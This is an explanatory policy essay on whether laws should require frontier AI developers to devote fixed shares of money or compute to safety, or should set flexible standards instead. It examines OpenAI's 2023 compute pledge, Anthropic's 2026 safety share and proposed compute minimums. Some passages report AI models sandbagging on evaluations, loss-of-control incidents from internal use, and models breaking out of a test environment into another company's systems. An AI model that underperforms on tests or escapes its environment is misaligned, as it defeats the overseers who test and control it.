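# Required safety spending and testing for frontier AI developers, compared with flexible standards

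## What can be required: money, compute or tests

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and software, answer questions in most fields and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Governments worry that they could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or could escape their developers' control. The companies therefore do safety research to make models less likely to cause harm, alongside capability research to make them more capable, and each company largely decides how to divide its resources between the two. Some lawmakers and researchers want the law to make part of that decision by setting a minimum amount of money or computing power for safety, or a list of dangers that every developer must test for. Others prefer an industry-wide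 standard of care that lets each developer decide how much to spend and what to test.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

Lawmakers usually decide which developers a law covers by compute, the processing capacity needed to train, study and run models. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the two most important definitions. California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts stricter duties on those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The European Union's AI Act applies its safety requirements from 10²⁵ FLOP. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the Californian threshold and around fifteen between the two thresholds, according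 to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Anthropic has proposed a different threshold for a federal law. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue passed $500 million or its yearly AI research budget passed $1 billion. The research condition would include a well-funded developer that has little to sell yet.

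All of these figures are proxies for danger. Developers can now make a model more capable by using more compute when it runs, so a model from a small training run may still deserve attention. The EU partly addresses this by allowing its AI Office to designate models below the threshold.

### Why developers may do too little safety work

A company has its own reasons to sell a safe product. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of American food, chemical and pollution rules, give the example of a food processor, which soon loses its business if its products make people ill. They add that private interests and public goals only partly overlap. For AI, there are several reasons to expect a gap between the two.

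Much of the harm would fall on people who neither make the model nor buy it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research on general-purpose AI, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Changes to companies' pledges are some sign of this pressure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models neared danger limits, and that some of them cited conditions about what competitors do. This finding does not show that any of them cut safety research, because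 it concerns pledges to pause rather than safety budgets.

Safety research also benefits rivals that did not fund it. If one laboratory works out how to detect deception in a model and publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free, so each has some reason to wait for the others to do the work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats this free-riding as a cause of systematic underinvestment, even where every developer agrees that the work is worth doing. Reputation creates a similar problem. One bad accident could damage the whole sector, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, a comparison that appears in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). A careful developer therefore also protects competitors that do not share the expense.

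In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider's safety training lowers accident costs for all of them, but the provider recovers only part of that gain through negotiated fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The firms that buy access generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice and leaves out catastrophes, which are the main worry of people who propose legal minimums.

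None of these arguments establishes how large the shortfall is, which matters because lawmakers who set a minimum have to pick a number.

### What a rule can fix

The most direct requirement is a spending floor, a legal minimum of money, compute or staff time that a firm must put into a stated purpose. Money is easy to add up but is a poor measure of effort, since a developer can spend a great deal on salaries and chips and learn nothing. Compute is closer to the scarce input. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a laboratory's compute among customers, capability research and safety research, so any extra compute for safety has to come out of one of the other two. Gan points out that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running a finished one, but that it is harder to tell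 safety research from capability research. A floor in staff time would have the same problem, because one researcher may do both kinds of work in a week.

A law can also name the tests, as the EU's code of practice does in part by listing the risks that developers must assess. It can require a safety framework, which is a developer's published plan for identifying severe risks and responding to them. Or it can set a required result, such as a limit on the chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a monthly limit of this kind along with minimum compute shares.

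Coglianese and Lazer sort rules like these by the point at which they intervene in a firm's work. Technology-based rules require specific equipment or steps. Performance-based rules set a required result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based rules require the firm to plan. American meat and poultry plants have worked under a management-based rule since the late 1990s. Each plant has to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, choose the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. Government inspectors can review the plan and take their own samples.

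A spending floor does not fit neatly into this scheme. Like a technology rule, it regulates what the firm does, but it sets only the amount, so a developer could satisfy it with research that helps nobody. A list of required tests also prescribes means, in this case the means of gathering information. It becomes a rule about results only if the law sets a pass mark, such as a ban on releasing any model that gives real help with a biological weapon.

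Coglianese and Lazer argue that rules about results work where the government can measure results cheaply, and that rules about means work where firms are similar and their technology is stable. Frontier AI meets neither condition well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and that computer scientists cannot yet give quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harm. Having only a handful of frontier developers might make it easier to regulate them alike, but the best systems change from month to month. By this reasoning, a planning duty is the natural choice.

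It comes with a serious condition, which Coglianese and Lazer work out in a small model. A firm first compares the cost of planning, *C*, with the payoff it expects from carrying the plan out, E(*M*). Once it has planned, it learns the true payoff, *M*. Four cases follow:

- If E(*M*) exceeds *C* and *M* turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any law.
- If E(*M*) falls short of *C* but *M* turns out positive, the government only has to make the firm plan. Massachusetts relied on this in a law that obliges heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry them out. About 80 percent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of their projects anyway.
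- If E(*M*) exceeds *C* but *M* turns out negative, the firm plans willingly and then needs a push to follow through.
- If E(*M*) falls short of *C* and *M* is negative too, the government needs penalties at both stages.

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. Safety work that mostly benefits rivals and strangers seems to be an example of it. If so, a law that required only plans would produce mainly paperwork.

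A flexible standard requires firms to meet a shared level of care but leaves the means and the amount to each firm. It is community-wide when one level applies to every developer and is set by a statute, a regulator or an industry-wide agreement. Holding each developer to its own plan instead makes compliance easy for a company that promises little. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would create a community-wide standard. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, describes the bill's single standard as the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", which competing licensed verifiers would apply with methods of their own choosing. Because verifiers would compete for developers' business, they would have a reason to interpret "adequate" leniently. To counter this, the bill would let the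 government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unsound.

### How much testing counts as testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards hold. Almost every large developer runs evaluations, so it is more useful to ask how much those evaluations cover. Coverage depends on which risks a developer tests for, which models it tests, at which stages of use it tests them, and how much effort it puts in.

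Gaps in the range of risks are the easiest to see from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a zero for justifying exclusions because the framework doesn't explain why it leaves out risks such as persuasion or automated AI research. Gaps in the range of models are harder to spot because leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than their public ones, and a careful test of a public model reveals little about the internal systems.

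The stage of use has become the most pressing of the four. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, observe that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risk also depends on how developers use and govern their models internally. The year 2026 brought the first real-world incidents of what *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) classes as "bounded" loss of control, the middle of three degrees, and all of them originated in internal use.

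Effort matters because a quick test can miss what a more thorough one would find. In experiments, models have sometimes performed worse when being evaluated than at other times, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators have to work to draw out the most a model can do.

A company can test for a broad range of risks and still test at the wrong stages. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grading, OpenAI came first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and varied work with external testers, though its grade was only a C+. The same graders told it to evaluate the risks of internal use before models go into broad internal use, rather than after. A law that specified only which risks to test for would do little about this timing problem, and a developer could comply by running one quick test per risk on each model it released.

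### The case for fixed requirements and the case against

People who favour fixed requirements are concerned about firms that are reluctant to act on safety. A regulator can check whether a developer met a required number or ran the tests on a list, such as those for biological weapons, without first deciding what "adequate" means. A fixed minimum also binds every competitor at once, so a cautious developer loses less ground by paying for safety. Voluntary arrangements offer no such assurance. The pause pledges have already weakened, and earlier research found that companies kept voluntary AI commitments unevenly. CSIS makes a related point about Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find software flaws, which Anthropic chose in 2026 to give only to a limited set of vetted organisations. No authority could have compelled that choice, and another company might have chosen differently.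 That example concerns release rather than spending, but a safety budget that depends on managers' goodwill can also disappear if they change their minds.

One argument against fixed requirements is that AI changes quickly while major legislation takes years, so a list of tests may be out of date when it comes into force. Rules that prescribe methods can also remove the incentive to find cheaper or better ones. Requiring every developer to devote the same share of money or compute to safety may demand too much of those whose models pose little danger and too little of those whose models pose a lot. Because safety and capability research overlap, a developer can also meet a minimum share by reclassifying existing work as safety work. A list of tests can draw staff away from dangers that nobody thought to include. CSIS notes that developers prefer flexible rules and want to keep the independence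 to make decisions that fit their own products and business models. This is a reason to look hard at their arguments, but the objections about speed and reclassification do not depend on who raises them.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

Lawmakers have so far required planning, testing and disclosure. California makes large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it, the EU requires evaluation and risk management, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing. None of these laws appears to fix a share of money, compute or staff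 time for safety. Kodama and Chen list no such minimum in their summary of the Californian and European rules, and CSIS lists none in its comparison of six state bills, the EU's code, one set of international commitments and Anthropic's own proposal. The closest is a bill proposed by California State Senator Josh Becker, which would make major developers dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). The evidence is thinner outside America and Europe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes South Korea's AI act as a set of requirements for "high-impact" systems and China's safety governance framework as non-binding guidance, and mentions no spending share in either.

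## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and what laboratories report spending

No law appears to require developers to devote a fixed share of their resources to safety, but OpenAI pledged a share voluntarily in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's earlier alignment team. They wanted to solve the main technical problems within four years by building an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and running it on large amounts of compute. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

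Leike wrote at the time that 20 percent was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But OpenAI described the new team as its main research bet on the problem and said it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted compute that the new team never used. It did narrow the pledge by saying the team's work came on top of existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. It did not explain whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received.

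### A fixed amount inside a growing company

The most important words in the pledge are "to date", which limit it to the compute that OpenAI had in July 2023, when the total was about to grow very quickly. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured over the next four years, which sounds like a fifth of everything the company would acquire until 2027.

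If total compute doubles every six months, it grows fourfold each year, and a reserve equal to 20 percent of the starting stock makes up 20/4^*t* percent of the total after *t* years. Six months is a fast but realistic doubling time. Gan notes from Anthropic's accounts that the company's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, although spending is only a rough guide to physical computing power.

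OpenAI's own capacity figures give a slightly slower growth rate. *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г.*, an article on the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg, reports that finance chief Sarah Friar put the company's capacity at 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, an increase of about 3.2 times. Gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's compute probably grew faster than this. The table applies both growth rates to a reserve fixed at 20 percent of the starting stock.

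| Time since the pledge | Total compute, if it doubles every six months | Reserve as a share of that total | Reserve as a share, at OpenAI's 2024–2025 growth in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| One year | 4 | 5% | 6.3% |
| Two years | 16 | 1.25% | 2.0% |
| Four years | 256 | 0.08% | 0.2% |

OpenAI could have kept its promise to the letter and still have given its safety team well under one percent of its compute by the end of the pledge period. The team would have received a large amount by the standards of 2023, which might have been very useful in a field where many experiments need only modest models. But that amount would not have kept pace with the models it was meant to make safe. Any legal minimum calculated from a single date's figures would also shrink as a share of the total.

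### How the pledge ended

OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year. In May 2024 it announced Sutskever's departure, Leike resigned two days later, and the company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other work. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the small base on which the pledge was calculated.

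OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and gave the team much less than the pledge implied. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between quarterly meetings. According to Kahn's sources, senior staff routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

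Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One source said it could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent in each, or one or two percent for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. If total compute doubled every six months, 20 percent a year would have come to about 0.4 percent of all the compute OpenAI ran over the four years, and 5 percent a year to about 0.1 percent. Getting most of the compute in the last year would have been worse for the research, because the team had set itself a four-year deadline and would have had little time left to use it.

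Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared for their jobs and others because they feared losing their shares in the company. OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back vested equity if they criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would change its exit paperwork. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and staff forced Altman's return, but another said it had been there from the beginning.

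This is strong evidence that the team did not get the compute. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's total effort, because the 2023 announcement let other teams contribute and nobody has published how much compute they used. OpenAI could have settled the question with a few figures, but it gave Kahn none. The sources also said that when Sutskever stopped taking part, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. If they are right, the commitment depended on one executive's influence within the company.

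Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in general terms and gave no figure to replace the 20 percent. They wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and they stressed rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones.

### What Anthropic counted in July 2026

Anthropic has since published an estimate of how much compute it actually uses for safety. In September 2026, it proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents that do it, and where the compute goes. Anthropic took a snapshot of its own compute from 13 to 20 July, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*. About 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and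 development went to safety. The share was about 12 percent in the part of that research that AI led, so it must have been below 6 percent in the rest.

The estimate is rough because, as Gan points out, it relies on best-effort labels covering a single week. One large training run that week could have changed the safety share noticeably. The share is also a reconstruction, not a budget figure. In the registration statement for its share offering, Anthropic says it moves one pool of compute between research, model development, customers and internal use, and that it plans and assesses the pool as a whole rather than workload by workload.

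When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work and for that reason called its figures conservative, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. How much this lowers the reported safety share depends on the amount of mixed work. If mixed work took up another 10 percent of research compute, splitting it evenly would raise the safety share from 6 to 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would raise the share to 16 percent.

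The figure covers only research compute, not the compute Anthropic uses to serve customers. From the company's accounts, Gan estimates that paying customers account for at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. If research took roughly two-thirds of the total, safety research would have used about 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute that week. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. That report mistakes two separate shares of research compute for a range covering the whole company, and safety research for safety monitoring.

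The 6 percent and OpenAI's 20 percent have different bases, so they can't be compared directly. By July 2026, three years after the pledge, a reserve of 20 percent of OpenAI's 2023 compute would have shrunk to between 0.3 and 0.6 percent of its total compute at the growth rates above. Anthropic's share, at around 4 percent, would be several times larger. This comparison crosses two companies and relies on assumptions about both, but it shows how much a headline percentage depends on its base.

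Outsiders cannot yet check Anthropic's labels. The company says it will give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and that they will monitor measures like these. It also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

### What the other developers publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable safety share for 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of these four companies and Anthropic uses for research, training and serving models. Calculating a safety share would also require knowing what the chips were used for, and only the companies have that information.

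OpenAI has published a 20 percent figure that is easy to confuse with its old pledge. In August 2026, after its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers and that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. If the system covered every workload, monitoring would use one-sixth of total compute, since it would add 20 units to each 100. If it covered half of them, the share would be about 9 percent. The true share is probably smaller still, because OpenAI limits the system to its riskiest work. The figure measures compute for supervising models in use and does not show how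 much OpenAI gives to safety research.

### Work that serves both purposes

It is hard to decide whether monitoring should count as safety. A monitor that stops an AI agent from attacking someone else's computers clearly serves safety, but it also lets a company run more agents on its own research. Soni reported that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that a screening system checked each action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000. Without some kind of screening, Anthropic would presumably have to use fewer agents or accept more risk. The connection between safeguards and capability work was more direct at OpenAI, which paused some of its training for two weeks while it hardened its research systems and made that work a condition of resuming capability work.

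Training on human feedback is even harder to classify as safety or product spending. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid insults. In 2023 OpenAI named the method as one of the techniques it was using to align AI, and AIwire reported that it was one of the three pillars of the company's earlier alignment research. But the same training is also a large part of what turns a raw language model into the instruction-following assistant that customers pay for. A developer that counted all of it as safety spending could include much of the cost of finishing each product.

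Interpretability, research into the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour, seems easier to defend as safety spending. OpenAI planned to automate it to search models for signs of dangerous internal processes. Its direct result is an explanation rather than a better model, although an engineer who learns why a model fails at a task can use that knowledge to improve it.

The most awkward example is the central aim of the 2023 team, an automated alignment researcher, which OpenAI presented as safety work. Three years later, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI described its progress towards an automated AI researcher and said that such a system could also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. The two systems are probably much the same, because one that can design and run alignment experiments can also design and run experiments that make models more capable, and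 the compute that trained it served both purposes. If OpenAI had delivered the full 20 percent in 2023, an accountant applying Anthropic's rule today might count a good part of it as capability work.

### Drawing the line

One way to separate safety work from general capability work is to look at results. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, combined dozens of models' scores on tests of general ability into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely each safety test followed that score. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Others, such as some tests of social bias, did not. When a safety test closely follows general ability, a developer can improve its score just by training a bigger model, then present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this practice safetywashing,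 and they argue that safety research should aim at goals that ordinary capability gains do not achieve by themselves.

The study is a useful warning about test scores but is of limited help in setting budgets. It covered models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may have changed. It also examined tests, whereas a spending rule requires classifying projects. A project can aim to improve something that doesn't improve with general ability and still produce, as a by-product, a method that makes models more capable.

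Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing workload with its owner, chips, hours, code and data, and that AI systems and human reviewers then sort the workloads into capability and everything else. Their rule is stricter than Anthropic's because it counts any work that improves capability as capability, even if the work also improves safety. Much human-feedback training and most work on an automated researcher would therefore count as capability. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but they think this matters little as long as nobody can use the compute outside the capability category to make large capability gains.

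That view suits their purpose, which is to verify that companies are slowing capability research. Mistakenly counting safety work as capability research only makes the slowdown look smaller than it is. Under a minimum safety share, the same mistake would deny a developer credit for useful work, and the developer might drop that work in favour of something easier to label. A looser rule brings back the risk that developers will relabel existing work as safety. In Gan's modelling, discussed in a later section, it also matters a good deal whether safety work advances capability.

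The checks in the proposal are more specific than anything a company has reported. Each company would publish its compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would verify it. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, drawn in proportion to the compute they used. If mislabelled projects used a tenth of the compute outside that category, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one, though someone would still have to recognise it from a short description. Dean and Larsen list misclassified capability work among the attacks that worry them most, and they note that it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

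They think that stronger auditing could hold the total error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be precise enough to check a slowdown in which capability research might fall from two-thirds of compute to a fifth, but it may be too imprecise to check a safety floor. If the 6 percent refers to a company's total compute, the margin of error would be larger than everything Anthropic appears to have spent on safety research in its sample week.

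## Proposals to require a fixed share for safety research

In October 2023, three months after OpenAI's pledge, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with about two dozen co-authors. They called on major technology companies and public research funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, a larger share than OpenAI had pledged. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024.

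"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argued that some problems, such as supervising a model that is more capable than its supervisors, will not go away as models improve, so research on them needs dedicated funding. It estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety.

The call had no legal force, and it specified no penalty and no body to check compliance. Its wording was also loose. "Ethical use" covers work on fairness and privacy as well as the severe dangers that frontier laws address. A large technology company's AI budget may also include advertising systems and chip design, so two companies could both claim to spend a third while doing very different things.

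Later expert statements kept the idea of a share for safety research, but not always the one-third figure. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, repeated that figure in Beijing in March 2024. In Venice that September, it called for international funds for independent safety research that would grow to a "significant fraction" of the world's AI research spending. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling its pace. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, notes that the request is general enough to cover many measures. Some forecasters soon proposed specific numbers.

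### Minimum shares of compute

The most detailed plan for a legal minimum is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It proposes slowing the development of more capable AI to allow more time to make it safe. The slowdown would free a lot of compute, and the paper proposes rules for how companies should use it. Each frontier company in the United States would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. At most 5 percent would remain for making models more capable.

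These are shares of all the company's compute, while the 2023 call was for a share of a research budget. Safety would get 25 of the 30 units left after customers, or five-sixths of all research compute. Anthropic's July 2026 sample and Gan's reading of its accounts suggest that the company uses about 4 percent of its compute for safety research and roughly 60 percent for other research. The plan would increase safety's share about sixfold and cut the share for other research by more than nine-tenths.

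The paper suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. It proposes adjusting the rules until the scheme produced safety results without much capability progress, and only then raising the minimum to about 25 percent. It also recommends a trial of a 5 to 20 percent minimum now. Its modelling of the full shares starts from the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. The authors' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

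Auditors would check whether the company had published what it did with its safety compute, so they would not have to sort safety research from capability research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. Companies would publish their results and code by default, with exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

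The customer share needs safeguards because a developer could sell computing time to an outside firm, have that firm use it to generate training data, and buy the data back. The plan would bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Third-party or government auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check that work reported as customer use really was. The plan names no specific penalty, though its authors think interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares if the government were willing to punish violations harshly.

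### Senator Becker's bill

California State Senator Josh Becker announced his Frontier AI Safety Act around the start of October 2026. According to KALW, the act would require major AI developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and submit to independent verification. KALW's report did not specify the percentage, any penalty, which developers count as major, or whether research would be measured in money, compute or staff time.

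Becker may not have settled these points. He announced the bill during a two-day forum he hosted to find out what safety research companies were doing and what was missing. He called AI an "existential risk" and asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The comparison is a reason for caution in general, but not for requiring a fixed share for safety research in particular.

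The legislature was out of session at the time. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a package of AI bills once members returned. Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for that package on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists state safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown among them. Becker's idea of a minimum share for safety research has a sponsor, but it is not on that list.

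| Proposal | Who would be bound | Minimum for safety | Share of what | Who would check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and others, 2023 | Major technology companies and public funders, by choice | One third | AI research and development budget | Nobody named | None |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Frontier companies in the United States | About 5 percent at first, later perhaps 25 | All compute | Auditors inside the companies | Not specified |
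| Becker's bill, as KALW reported it | "Major" AI developers | Not stated | Research, in an unstated unit | An independent verifier | Not stated |

### The argument over a fixed share

Supporters and many sceptics of a required share agree that AI companies may invest too little in safety. The Institute for Progress doubts that the government should slow AI now, but it warns that competition could push companies to invest in capabilities ahead of monitoring and control. A legal minimum would bind all companies at once. Supporters and sceptics disagree about whether that minimum should be a percentage.

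One objection is that nobody has derived the percentages from an estimate of how much safety research is needed. The 2023 paper's reasons for spending more would support a quarter or a half about as well as a third. The AI Futures Project calls its proposals tentative and says they came from less than a week of brainstorming. It suggests starting with a low percentage and adjusting it, which is sensible if someone can tell whether the extra research is working. Regulators can count published papers quickly, but they may not learn for years whether the papers made any model safer.

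The publication rule has an acknowledged weakness. A company won't want to use its newest code and methods in experiments it has to publish, so its researchers may turn to older or simpler systems, and the results may be less relevant to the models that matter. The proposal would let researchers ask an auditor for permission to withhold more, but auditors would have to make sure that any capability progress is still published. The auditor would then have to decide what counts as capability progress, which is much of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. The rule still helps, because auditors would make fewer such decisions than if they had to classify every project.

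The paper also criticises fixed shares for causing most of their delay while models are still relatively weak. It argues that the delay would be more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models could help with the safety work. A fixed share also gives a company no reward for choosing a safer but costlier design or for withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. The paper instead favours a cap on risk, under which outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe and the government would limit it, perhaps to an average of 1 percent a month.

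A cap on risk also has faults, which make up much of the case for requiring a fixed share of compute. Assessors would have to estimate the risk of events that have never happened, while companies pressed them for lower estimates. A government could also use the assessors' judgement to punish a company it disliked. A compute share applies to every company alike, and a bribed official would find it harder to explain away a breach. According to the paper, a cap also rewards low risk in the near term and may do little for research that pays off years later, whereas a minimum share funds such work directly.

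Opponents also worry about lost benefits and about China. The Institute for Progress points out that more advanced AI could bring faster growth and new cures, which slowing it could delay. The 70 percent customer share would partly make up for this, since people would get more use out of existing models. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress depends on copying theirs. These figures are the forecasters' own judgements. The United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked close, but this depends on officials noticing the danger in time.

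### Reaching 20 percent without doing more safety work

The effect of a spending floor depends on how companies meet it. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 6 for safety, close to Anthropic's estimate of its own share. A new law requires reported safety compute to be at least 20 percent of reported research compute. The developer can comply by reporting more safety compute or less research compute.

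The developer could comply honestly by moving 14 units from capability research to safety, which would cut capability work by about 15 percent. To avoid that cut, it could instead add compute for safety, using new chips or chips that now serve customers. It would need 17.5 extra units rather than 14, because each added unit also increases the total. Safety would then have 23.5 of 117.5 units, or one fifth.

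The developer could instead raise its reported share to 20 percent by relabeling its work without changing it. It could count 14 units of capability research as safety research, and training on human feedback would be an obvious choice. It could also reclassify 70 units of research as product development or customer service, which would leave 6 units of safety research out of a total of 30.

| Response | Reported safety compute | Reported research compute | Actual safety work | Actual capability work |
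|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6 | 100 | 6 | 94 |
| Move 14 units to safety | 20 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Add 17.5 units for safety | 23.5 | 117.5 | 23.5 | 94 |
| Relabel 14 units as safety | 20 | 100 | 6 | 94 |
| Remove 70 units from the base | 6 | 30 | 6 | 94 |
| Relabel 6 units and remove 40 | 12 | 60 | 6 | 94 |

In every row after the first, the reported share is exactly 20 percent. Relabelling one unit as safety research does as much to reach that share as removing five units from the base, because each unit in the base raises the safety requirement by only a fifth of a unit. A verifier short of time should therefore first check what the developer counts as safety research. But one large training run may account for many units, so a single decision to classify it as product work could shrink the base substantially.

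An annual total would not show whether the developer moved 14 units to safety research or relabelled existing work. The verifier would need the kind of job-by-job log that Dean and Larsen propose. If the developer really moved the units, some capability projects will have shrunk or stopped, and safety teams will be running jobs that did not exist before. If it relabelled, the same teams will be running much the same code under new project names. The log would have to begin before the law took effect, because a developer that expects a law can change its labels a year ahead and present them as long-standing practice.

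To catch a shrinking base, the verifier would have to account for every chip the developer owns or rents and check what became of any job moved out of the research category. Jobs that still train or test new models belong in the base. The verifier would also need to see the developer's contracts with outside firms, since a developer could pay a contractor to generate training data on the contractor's chips, a loophole similar to the one in the customer share.

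A floor on all compute, such as the AI Futures Project proposes, removes the incentive to pass research off as customer service, because both count in the total. If a developer used 100 units of compute for research and 50 to serve customers, a 20% floor would require 30 units of safety research, and the developer could understate its total only by hiding chips. However, the requirement grows with sales. A developer that won many new customers for an old and fairly safe model would have to do more safety research, even though its models had become no more dangerous.

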